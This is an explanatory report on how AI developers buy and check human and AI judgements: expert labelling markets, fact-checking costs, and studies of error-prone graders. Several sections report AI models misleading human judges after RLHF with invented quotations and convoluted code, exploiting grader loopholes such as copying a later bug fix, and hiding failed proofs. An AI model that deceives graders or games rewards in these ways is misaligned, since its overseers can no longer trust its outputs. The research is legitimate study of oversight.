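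Experts' job descriptions have changed accordingly. Fortune (2025) reports that Mercor, which began by matching programmers with employers, now hires consultants, lawyers, bankers and doctors to create tests and rubrics. Mercor's *Finance Expert*, a standing advertisement for investment bankers, includes a kind of project in which the banker builds a financial model of a company buyout from the company's official filings, then writes the rubric a grader will use to mark an AI's attempt wrong. Past rates were $100 to $130 an hour. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares this work to designing the bar exam.

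Large projects divide the labour further. Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa, is on a team of 40 that writes instructions based on fictional cases, such as telling the AI to write a pupil's developmental history from interview notes, school records and a medical report. A second team reviews the AI's answers and a third supplies further information, according to El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*. Kozak earns as much from 20 hours of this work a week as from 40 hours with real families.

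Experts still mark individual answers, especially when a developer wants to measure a model. In *Business Domain Expert*, Mercor advertises for 25 people in administration, marketing, human resources and accounting, at $60 to $80 an hour. Each solves one task and then ranks five models' attempts at it. Solving the task first helps them notice mistakes, but they have to produce a whole solution for every five attempts they rank.

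### Who judges, and at what price

Work in medicine combines the new and old kinds. Alice Chiao, who taught emergency medicine at Stanford, tests models with situations from her practice, asking questions as a patient and as a doctor. Gold (2026) reports in *This doctor is training AI to do her job* that Mercor's experts grade the responses with rubrics they write after consulting others in their field. Chiao intervenes when an answer is misleading, alarmist or unsafe.

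Advertised pay varies widely even within a profession. Mercor advertises $60 to $150 an hour for lawyers, according to Dagens PS, but PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400. Creative work can pay as well as professional work. Poets can earn up to $150 an hour, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, while video editors can earn up to $45 an hour for captioning clips and rating generated videos. Teaching robots may not require specialists. The start-up micro1 pays hundreds of generalists to record themselves handling objects at home, according to Inc. Russia, citing the news site TechCrunch.

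| Domain | Who supplies the judgement | Form of the data | Published price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | mathematicians | problems with answer keys | no simulated software needed | Barber and Denain; Dagens PS |
| Code | programmers, often through tests they wrote for other reasons | a program, an instruction and tests | mostly $200–$2,000 a task; rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain; Kourabi and Patel |
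| Medicine | doctors | clinical cases, rubrics and graded answers | $110–$250 an hour | Gold; Dagens PS |
| Law | lawyers | legal questions and corrected answers | $60–$150 an hour; up to $400 for some | Dagens PS; PYMNTS |
| Finance | bankers and other finance experts | financial models, rubrics and explained marks | $60–$180 an hour | Mercor; Dagens PS |
| Creative work | poets, video editors | critiques, captions and ratings | up to $45–$150 an hour | Mint |
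| Smaller languages (Swedish) | Swedish speakers | labelled data | €26 an hour promised; some report as little as €3 | Dagens PS |
| Robotics | generalists | recordings of household tasks | – | Inc. Russia |
| Science | physicists | teaching and grading models | $170 an hour | PYMNTS |

The hourly rates come from advertisements, so they may be higher than actual earnings, and they don't give the price of a single judgement. Task prices allow a rough estimate of the time involved. If experts receive two thirds of the price and earn $111 an hour, a task priced at $200 to $2,000 pays for roughly 1.2 to 12 hours of writing, solving and checking. The real figure is lower when part of the price goes to programmers. By comparison, contractors in the 2017 Atari experiments needed only seconds per judgement.

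Hourly pay is a poor guide to which abilities are expensive to train. A poet can earn as much as a lawyer, but the value of an hour's work to a developer depends on whether the judgement can be reused. A mathematician can write an answer key that works for every attempt at a problem. A poet's rating applies to only one poem and partly reflects that poet's taste, so the developer needs more ratings from more people. Programmers have been writing tests for decades, which makes code unusual. Demand for tests that models haven't yet seen is high enough that, Kourabi and Patel believe, companies are buying failed start-ups just for their private code.

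In experimental science, the $170 pays only for an opinion. A physicist can judge within an hour or so whether a proposed experiment is sensible, but finding out whether it works requires running it, and laboratory time is a separate expense. Medicine has the same limitation, though less obviously. Chiao can recognise an unsafe answer from decades of practice, but she doesn't observe what happens to a patient who follows it.

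Translation partly solves the separate problem of scarce speakers. Kourabi and Patel say that vendors can collect expert data in any language and have a model translate it. This would work for translating a medical fact or a proof from English into Swedish, but it would help much less with whether a Swedish answer sounds natural or suits local custom, which only somebody familiar with Sweden can judge. Pay for such work appears to vary widely. According to a report by the Finnish broadcaster Yle, relayed by Dagens PS, one company promised Swedish-speaking labellers €26 an hour or more, while workers on LinkedIn described earning as little as €3.

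The household recordings for robots are demonstrations rather than verdicts on a robot's actions. Developers need them because the internet contains a vast record of how people write but no comparable record of how it feels to pick up a cup. The people making these recordings are supplying the kind of raw material that developers of language models got for free.

A judgement has a market price only if somebody has found a way to package it. The table therefore leaves out abilities for which nobody can write a convincing task, and judgement may limit training most for these abilities. Coverage is also uneven across occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 sets of public test tasks with 923 American occupations, and finds 208 occupations in which at least one kind of task has five or more test questions. They include 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics,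 but only 15 of 60 in science and 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. The map counts only public tests, and developers may own private ones that fill some of the gaps. Mercor has a commercial interest in these gaps because it sells material that would fill them. It states on its home page that it has worked with the legal AI company Harvey on 1,749 tasks that attorneys built across 24 areas of practice.

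### The market in late 2026

The minimum wage that Christiano and his co-authors used in 2017 to estimate the cost of their labels is far below what experts now earn. Malone (2026) reports in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* that recruiters were offering specialists $100 an hour or more by November 2026. Lower-paid general labelling still exists. Dagens PS cites data that Mercor compiled from job sites, in which the average AI trainer earns $31 an hour, simple tasks pay $12 to $25, and licensed professionals earn $75 to $200.

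Mercor lists its average pay as $91 an hour on its home page and $111 on its page for experts, while its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told the magazine Fast Company it was about $125. At $91 an hour, the marking in the worked example would cost $14.6 million instead of $17.8 million, still more than the cost of the automatic graders. All three averages come from the company, which has an interest in attracting applicants.

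Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. By June, revenue had reached an annual rate of $2 billion, before payments to contractors.

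Other sellers have also grown. Surge, which supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, has passed $1 billion in revenue without venture capital and has hundreds of thousands of workers, according to Dagens PS, again citing Fast Company. Advisor Perspectives reports that Surge was valued at $25 billion in 2025. Inc. Russia puts annualised revenue at over $1 billion for Handshake and $500 million for micro1. Snorkel AI told Reuters, in *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*, that its annualised revenue had risen from roughly $20 million to over $350 million in a year.

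Together these five companies take in about $5 billion a year, roughly a quarter of what OpenAI alone expected to spend on research computing in 2026. So the newer figures also show much less spending on labelling than on research computing. They omit in-house labelling, which Barber and Denain, as well as Kourabi and Patel, describe as growing. OpenAI is building its own team to avoid paying the vendors' margins. Gold quotes a much larger estimate from the data company PitchBook, that the industry is worth at least $17 billion, but this may not refer to annual sales.

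### Whether experts are scarce

Foody told Fast Company that AI developers want three to four times as much work as Mercor can supply. The available figures don't fit very well with a shortage of qualified people, since one would then expect Mercor to hire nearly all it can find and keep them busy. Sacra counts over 300,000 people in Mercor's talent pool, over 100,000 hired to date and over 30,000 active in a given week. Mercor claims to accept only 1–2% of applicants, according to the news site Bianet, and some of those it turned away say they have doctorates.

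Contractors who are accepted don't seem to work long hours. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. At $111 an hour, that is about 36,000 hours a day, or between eight and nine hours a week for each contractor. Many have other jobs and may not want more work. But a communications expert whom Bianet calls Victoria wanted more hours and couldn't get them. After her project's workforce tripled, her billed hours fell from 20 a week to a total of three over her last two weeks, and she spent the rest of the time refreshing a screen in case a task appeared.

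One worker's experience doesn't disprove a shortage across a company with thousands of specialities, because a developer who needs civil rights attorneys can't use idle copywriters instead. But Mercor's margins also suggest that experts aren't scarce. Its gross margin rose from 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子's (2026) Chinese summary of the leaked documents, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. If developers were bidding for a fixed supply of experts, the experts should have been able to claim a growing share of the money, but their share shrank. A change in what Mercor sells could also explain this, so the evidence is weak at best.

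Most people who build tasks name quality control as the bottleneck. One founder told Barber and Denain that his company would be earning more if not for one thing, the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required standard. Researchers at the developers that buy the tasks described the same difficulty, which makes it less likely that sellers mention it only to justify their prices.

Part of the work is closing loopholes. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may copy the fix from a later version of the code. Builders discover such tricks by watching models use them, then repair the grader and test it again, often many times. They also have to make sure that each task can be solved. When a model fails every attempt, the task may be hard or impossible, so builders check by having a second expert try it without seeing the answer. This adds to the time the first expert spent writing the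 task.

Managers also have to check that the experts are using their own judgement. A contractor paid by the hour or task can save effort by asking a language model for the critique, and Mercor has caught some people doing this, a spokeswoman said in the article Mint carries. The company requires contractors to install time-tracking software. If Mercor misses a case, the developer pays an expert's rate for an AI's opinion, and errors the AI shares with the model in training will seem to have been approved independently. The critique may be fluent and mostly correct, so only another expert is likely to notice.

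Pressure to produce more can make the work worse. On Victoria's project, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay from people who exceeded it. Bianet reports that the rubrics kept changing and that team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks. Hiring more people under these conditions produces more judgements, but also more that someone should check. One researcher told Barber and Denain about a shortage of good managers, which matters more when experts' work can't be taken on trust.

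Experts who can write useful problems may become scarcer as models improve, because training a model on a task it solves at every attempt no longer improves it. Contractors now have to write problems hard enough to make the model fail. According to Dagens PS, Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who works for Surge, writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, and the latest ChatGPT answers them in half an hour. If his experience is typical of mathematics, the number of people who can still write useful problems is falling, regardless of how many can mark answers. This may not apply to subjects where models still make ordinary mistakes.

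Vendors are trying to reduce the expert time each task needs. At Snorkel, people devise the scenarios, tasks and rubrics, and AI does much of the laborious checking. Its chief executive, Alex Ratner, told Reuters that all the data of value to AI developers will have some human input for the foreseeable future, and that all of it will also need automated methods, a combination his company sells. This division of labour is plausible for defects that software can detect, such as a test that fails on the reference solution, but an expert still has to decide whether the reference solution is right.

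## Experiments on people judging fluent text

Much of what people want from a language model is prose, and they can rate prose much faster than they can check it. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowd workers 30p to rate the overall quality of two answers. Workers typically earned over £13 an hour, so they spent at most about 40 seconds rating each answer. Other workers received 60p to look for errors in two answers. They had less than a minute and a half for each answer, although they were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

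Proper checking takes much longer. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three native speakers of Japanese each checked the same 1,952 claims from written answers. For every claim, they read the question and the whole answer, looked through up to ten web pages, and recorded a verdict with the passage that supported it. Together they spent 294 hours, or about three minutes per verdict. At that speed, one person would need 1 hour 45 minutes to check an answer containing 35 claims.

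### The cost of checking every claim

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measures accuracy claim by claim. It splits an answer into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and calculates the share that a chosen source supports. If Wikipedia supports 21 of the 35 facts in a biography, the biography scores 60%. The researchers asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and hired freelance fact-checkers at $15 to $25 an hour. The biographies averaged between 26 and 41 facts, depending on the system, and each cost $4 to check. At those rates, the checkers spent roughly half a minute or less on each fact, presumably because one Wikipedia page held most of the evidence. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity, which searches the web, 71.5%.

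Min and colleagues also automated the check, using software to fetch passages from Wikipedia and a language model to judge whether they supported each fact. The estimated scores differed from the human ones by less than 2%, and they used the method to score 6,500 biographies that would have cost $26,000 to check by hand. But the overall score can be accurate even when individual verdicts are wrong. A checker that wrongly accepts ten facts and wrongly rejects ten others still gets the right score. When ChatGPT was the judge, most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts. In training, such mistakes would reward a model for particular false statements.

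Later checkers kept the same basic design. *FactAlign* (2024) follows FActScore and another checker, SAFE, in splitting an answer into statements, writing search queries, retrieving evidence and giving verdicts. It then uses the verdicts to train a model. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore. Verdicts have become cheap. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026), 2,708 GPT-5.4 verdicts on medical claims cost $15.19, or about half a cent each. *MUCH* (2025) reports spending about $50 on 13,000 requests to older GPT models.

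The table applies these prices to 130,000 answers, the fewest that InstructGPT's contractors can have ranked, and assumes 35 claims in each.

| Method | One answer | 130,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker's overall rating, at Hosking and colleagues' rate | about $0.20 | about $25,000 |
| Fact-checker using Wikipedia, at Min and colleagues' rate | $4 | $520,000 |
| Web search at three minutes a claim and $20 an hour | $35 | $4.6 million |
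| The same search by an expert at $111 an hour | $194 | $25 million |
| GPT-5.4, verdicts only | about $0.20 | about $25,000 |

Many of InstructGPT's answers would have contained fewer claims, and the GPT-5.4 figure leaves out the cost of finding evidence. Even so, a developer can now have a machine check every claim in an answer for about what one crowd worker's general impression of it costs. Checking by hand is affordable when the answers are on a known page, but costs tens of millions of dollars when an expert has to search for them.

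Verdicts that are easy to get are less useful when people disagree about which one is right. FActScore assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally and that the source never contradicts itself. Biographies fit these assumptions fairly well, and pairs of checkers agreed on 88% to 96% of facts, but about 70% of their disagreements concerned debatable facts. For example, checkers could disagree about whether Gerhard Fischer was an inventor, because Wikipedia's article on him is titled "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)" although he commercialised the metal detector and didn't invent it.

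Checkers agree less about science. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), they agreed on 73% of claims in the arts and humanities, but two people who each rejected one claim in six at random would agree 72% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.06 in the arts and humanities and 0.30 across all subjects. Verdicts from VeriScore, an automatic checker, matched people's about as well as people's matched each other's, with a kappa of 0.27, though the people mostly relied on evidence that VeriScore had retrieved. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), checkers who took a second look at 106 cases revised 65 of their annotations, though these cases seem to have been unusually difficult.

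### Confident wording and planted errors

To find out what an overall rating measures, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowd workers score 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and another group mark errors in them. Refusing to answer lowered the score most. Factual errors and statements that misrepresented the request lowered it much less.

They then varied the style of the answers by giving the models hidden instructions to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", cautiously, or in simple or complex language. Crowd workers marked errors in 1,500 answers, and the authors checked 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates. Without a style instruction, the workers found factual errors in 4.3% of answers and the authors in 20.3%. For assertive answers, the workers' figure fell to 2.2% while the authors' rose to 24.6%. For cautious answers, the figures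 were 7.1% and 12.5%. Even if every error the workers marked was real, they caught only about one in eleven of the assertive answers that contained errors, compared with more than half of the cautious ones.

Complex language made little difference to how many factual errors the workers reported. But it seemed to hide repetition, which the authors found in 15.2% of the complex answers and the workers found in 3.2%.

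The samples were small. If the authors divided their 300 answers evenly, they checked about 60 in each style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is about seven or eight answers. They also knew what they were testing, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. The gap between the authors' judgments and the workers' is harder to dismiss because it appears in every style.

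Answers that sounded more assertive received higher overall quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Ratings also rose with length until answers became repetitive. Good answers may simply sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't prove that an assertive tone raises ratings. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same quality rating. Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence about RLHF, because the models also differed in other ways.

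Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted errors in answers so they knew which ones were wrong. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, and Wu and Aji edited them. Some versions were correct, while others had minor factual errors, major factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. Each kind had a version of about 100 words and another of about 50. Some of the major errors were absurd, as in an answer about stress that recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

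The judges were 377 crowd workers, 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, and the models GPT-4 and Claude-1. They compared answers in pairs. Wu and Aji converted the results into chess-style ratings centred on 1000, where an answer with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

| Version of the answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
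| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Bad grammar, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Based on the crowd's ratings, the long correct answer would beat the long one with major errors only 59% of the time, counting ties as half a win, compared with 83% based on the experts' ratings. The crowd rated the long answer with major errors above the short correct one, but the experts didn't. The experts did rate the short correct answer about the same as a long one with several minor errors. Both AI judges preferred the long answer in that comparison.

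Rejecting Floga required no specialist knowledge, so the crowd's results are probably due more to inattention than to ignorance. The workers only had to spend 20 seconds on each comparison. The experts spent about two minutes, but they judged just 200 comparisons. Wu and Aji also chose them for their degrees and command of English, not for their knowledge of the subjects. The AI judges in both columns are several generations old.

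### Judges before and after RLHF

The answers in these experiments didn't change in response to the judges' opinions, whereas RLHF trains a model to give answers that judges approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared people's judgements of a model's outputs before and after RLHF.

In one task, the model answered questions about long passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. It had to choose between two possible answers and argue for its choice. Groups of three to five people without a time limit had determined the correct answers. In the other task, the model wrote programs to solve difficult algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, of which there were 34 on average.

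Wen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. For the questions they used a task-specific reward model, trained on people's verdicts on answers with supporting arguments, and a general one, trained on preference comparisons by users of the public website Chatbot Arena. For programming they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so the reward in training was whether a program passed the two simplest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

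The judges were 35 experienced readers from Upwork and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 readers and 20 students and dismissed those who were careless, agreed blindly with the model or cheated. Readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage, while students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and they didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. They judged outputs for 250 questions and 250 programming problems.

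| Setting | Rise in approval, percentage points | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted as right. Wen and colleagues measured it on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. The proportion of correct outputs barely changed in any setting. Guessing between two possible answers is wrong half the time, so the readers in the first row ended up doing worse than guessing. Training on their verdicts would push the model in the wrong direction more often than the right one.

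Error rates rose for 71% of judges in the first setting, 76% in the second and 90% in the third, so a few gullible judges don't explain the result. The judges didn't make less effort either. Students spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF than on earlier ones (an average of 558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for the later programs.

After RLHF, the models made different mistakes. Their arguments for wrong answers had often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence, but became more consistent and used plausible, invented quotations and statistics. Their programs became more tangled, so students relied on tests instead of following the logic. In one case, the RLHF model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program failed the student's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

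Wen and colleagues also trained the models with correctness as the reward. This time correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the wrong outputs more convincing.

### A re-examination of the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward for the reading questions could hardly have taught the model to answer correctly. The reward models saw the question, the options and the model's argument, but not the passage. The model being trained saw only an excerpt of fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of such excerpts as lacking enough information to settle the question. When neither the model nor its grader can work out the answer, the model can increase its reward only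 by sounding right. In their rerun of the original training, the model gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers.

They then repeated the training for the general reward model with the full passage available to both models. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too.

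In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept Llama 3.1 and the reasoning but again withheld the passages. Accuracy stayed near chance, yet they no longer saw it fall as the reward rose. The missing passages therefore explain why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but may not fully explain why accuracy fell in their rerun of the original. The model could still have become more misleading, since that requires only that people approve more answers without more of them being right. Nobody knows whether it did, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human judging.

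The programming result has similar but less severe problems. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that students found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain a model for this task. The reward was based on two easy tests, so the result is as much evidence about weak tests as about human judgement.

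Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since people with little time don't read long sources. Their appendix lists the training inputs without the passage, but the main text doesn't mention the omission. The reply is somewhat convincing for the reward model, because a judge who never opens the source may give much the same verdict as one who doesn't have it. It is less convincing for the model in training, since a developer has no reason to hide the material a question is about.

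The human half of the experiment still supports a narrower conclusion. Even before RLHF, readers with the passage in front of them accepted more than 40% of wrong answers, and training against a grader that couldn't check the facts produced answers that fooled them more often. The experiment didn't measure how often this happens when a developer gives the model and the grader the information they need, or how it changes with models much larger than 7 billion parameters.

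### Time, expertise and separate ratings

None of these experiments gave the same judges more time with the same answers, but lack of time was probably a large part of the problem for Wen and colleagues' readers. They had three minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens, which is about 3,750 words and takes roughly 15 minutes to read. Letting them read it all would require at least five times as much of their time per verdict. More time helps only if judges use it to consult the evidence, and the programming students had no reference solution to consult.

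According to *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), AI judges with a fact-checking tool chose the more accurate of two long factual answers more often than human annotators did. Without the tool, GPT-4o agreed with the correct verdict 63% of the time under a simple prompt and 78% under a longer one that, among other things, told it to write its own answer first. Mercor asks its business experts to do much the same before they rank models' attempts.

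Expertise helped the judges in Wu and Aji's study reject major errors, but they still treated length as a partial substitute for accuracy. Expertise also can't settle claims that are open to interpretation, and such claims caused most of the disagreements among Min and colleagues' fact-checkers.

A developer can also ask for a separate rating of each quality, so that good style doesn't compensate for false statements, but judges still have to look for the errors. Wu and Aji repeated their comparisons with separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language. This corrected GPT-4's preference for length over accuracy. Its accuracy rating was 1158 for short correct answers and 993 for long answers with several minor errors, whereas its overall ratings had ranked the long answers higher. The crowd showed no comparable improvement, with accuracy ratings of 963 for short correct answers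 and 955 for short answers with several major errors.

Separate ratings also influence each other. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer to a different question. The workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, which don't depend on the question. People who had just searched for errors also gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely, so a developer may get better overall ratings by asking about errors first.

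Checking facts one by one can miss what is wrong with an answer. FActScore counts only the statements an answer contains, so a model can raise its score by leaving out anything doubtful, including things the reader needs to know. Some of the arguments that misled Wen and colleagues' readers rested on subtle mistakes about cause and effect, which a checker could miss even after confirming every quotation. A grader can examine the steps of a mathematical proof, but an essay may leave its weakest step unstated. Developers can therefore buy reliable labels for factual accuracy more easily than for sound argument, and paying for more fact-checking won't make the labels for argument more reliable.

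## Grading studies of proofs, programs and answer keys

A proof with one false step may prove nothing, because everything after that step can depend on it, whereas an essay with a few false sentences can still be mostly true. If a proof has 20 steps and each is right 99% of the time, independently of the rest, all 20 are right with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%. The probability falls to 61% for 50 steps and 37% for 100. To write sound 20-step proofs 99% of the time, a model would have to get each step right 99.95% of the time. Programs are similar if one wrong line can make them fail.

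A grader can get a rough idea of an essay's accuracy by checking five of its 20 claims, but one who checks five of the 20 steps in a proof will miss a single bad step three times out of four. Once a grader finds the bad step, though, anyone who understands the subject can confirm that it's wrong. Graders of proofs should therefore agree more often than fact-checkers, who can read the same article and still disagree about whether Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. However, far fewer people are able to grade proofs.

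### Thirteen judges and 5,062 proofs

For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 judges to mark 5,062 proofs that six language models had written for 1,010 competition problems. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school pupils, or had reached the last stages of selection for it. About 84% of the problems were at school level and the rest at undergraduate level. About a tenth of the proofs had two markers, so each judge gave roughly 430 verdicts on average over four weeks, or 21 per working day.

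At that speed nobody could study a problem for hours. The judges saw the official solution where one existed, and they followed written rules about how many omissions a correct proof could contain. They could decline a proof that was beyond them, or mark a verdict as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of proofs. After the first several hundred proofs, the model o4-mini also listed possible flaws in each proof for them, without giving a verdict. The judges said the lists made them faster and more accurate. The lists don't seem to have swayed them, since their verdicts matched o4-mini's own about as often as before.

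When two people marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. Two judges who each err with probability p agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

which gives an error rate of about 5% for each judge. The same calculation gave about 16% for InstructGPT's contractors, so one verdict on a proof carries about twice as much information as one of their comparisons.

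The calculation assumes all judges err equally often, and that one judge's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely. The second assumption is doubtful because a well-hidden flaw is hard for everyone to find. Suppose both judges give the same wrong verdict on 5% of proofs. Each would have to err independently on about 5% of the remaining proofs to produce 90.4% agreement overall, so each judge's true error rate would be about 10%.

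The project coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because one judge had overlooked an error, which clearer instructions couldn't have prevented. The judges' mistakes were therefore mostly approvals of flawed proofs. If all their mistakes were of this kind, and if 57% of the twice-marked proofs were flawed, as in the whole corpus, each judge missed the flaw in about one in eleven flawed proofs. Wen and colleagues' readers, who had three minutes and no official solution, missed far more.

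### Right answers with wrong proofs

An answer key saves most of this labour because a program can compare final answers, but this doesn't check the reasoning. Dekoninck and colleagues measured the difference that checking it makes on 112 problems from competitions that ask only for an answer. They kept solutions with the right answer, letting a model try again if necessary, and had the judges mark the reasoning. Requiring a valid proof as well as the right answer lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

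The two models had similar scores when graded only on their answers. A developer training with an answer key would have rewarded unsound reasoning as much as sound reasoning, unless people also marked the steps.

The models rarely indicated that a proof had failed. Only 114 of more than 1,700 wrong solutions included an admission that the model couldn't solve the problem, and 109 of those came from o3. In one geometry problem, Grok 3 Mini verified the claim for an equilateral triangle, tried a few other triangles, and attributed the numerical discrepancies to rounding. At points where it seemed stuck, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same 2004 geometry problem in over 15 solutions, often to problems unrelated to geometry, and a grader who trusted citations would have accepted those solutions.

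AI judges came close to the human judges. On 292 proofs, GPT-5's verdict matched the human one 89.3% of the time, and a majority vote of five GPT-5 verdicts matched it 90.8% of the time. Grading the whole set with GPT-5 cost $118, or about 40 cents a proof. Among older models, single verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human verdict 85.4% of the time, and those from o3 matched it 83.1% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%, below the 64% that a judge would have scored by rejecting every proof. GPT-5's agreement with the human judges fell to 83.6% on undergraduate problems.

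Matching human verdicts is also a lenient test, because an AI judge isn't marked down for missing a flaw that people miss too. The researchers had four models grade their own work, and three judged it less accurately than other models' work. This is a problem for a developer who wants the same model to write and grade.

### What marking schemes repair

Competition markers can give a proof partial credit instead of only marking it right or wrong. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had five experts score 435 AI-written proofs from 0 to 7. When more than one expert scored a proof, their marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

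Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem from the official solutions, and the experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable. For a problem about polynomials, the scheme gave one point for reducing it to a simpler case, two for a counting argument, two for deriving its consequences, and two for proving a final lemma. The experts used the schemes as a guide and gave credit for valid approaches that the schemes didn't cover.

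Ma and colleagues then asked AI models to score the same proofs with different materials. The table gives the average distance from the experts' mark, in points, followed by how much the model over-scored (+) or under-scored (−) on average.

| Material supplied | o3 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.71 (+1.03) | 2.84 (+2.58) |
| Official solution added | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 2.74 (+2.45) |
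| Marking scheme added | 1.07 (−0.38) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.30 (+0.42) |
| Both added | 0.96 (−0.01) | 1.06 (+0.30) | 1.36 (+0.73) |

Without a marking scheme or official solution, all three models scored work too high, especially bad work. On proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points, o3 gave an average of 1.7 points too many. A marking scheme removed most of this excess, and an official solution alone removed much less.

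Dekoninck and colleagues found that official solutions made no significant difference to AI judges. This is compatible with the improvement from grading schemes because the tasks differ. A judge needs to find only one serious fault to reject a proof, and may be able to find it just by reading the proof. Partial credit depends on how much of the problem a proof has solved, and the scheme lists the milestones. Some of the improvement also comes from AI graders and experts using the same scheme. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme for the same problem, its marks moved further from the experts'.

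A proof's appearance can mislead a grader even when the grader has a marking scheme. Ma and colleagues read 50 solutions that o3 had repeatedly mismarked by two points or more while using a scheme. It had over-scored proofs with false central claims when they followed the scheme's layout or used sophisticated-looking methods. It had also treated fatal errors as small gaps in the explanation. Crowd workers similarly missed factual errors in assertive prose. However, o3 under-scored about as often as it over-scored, for example by taking off marks for an early slip in an otherwise correct proof.

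In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested graders by inserting errors into official solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They chose errors that the marking schemes would penalise, most often logical gaps. The 48 flawed solutions kept much of the structure of a correct one. Two experts' marks were within one point of each other on 85% of these solutions, but identical on only 58%.

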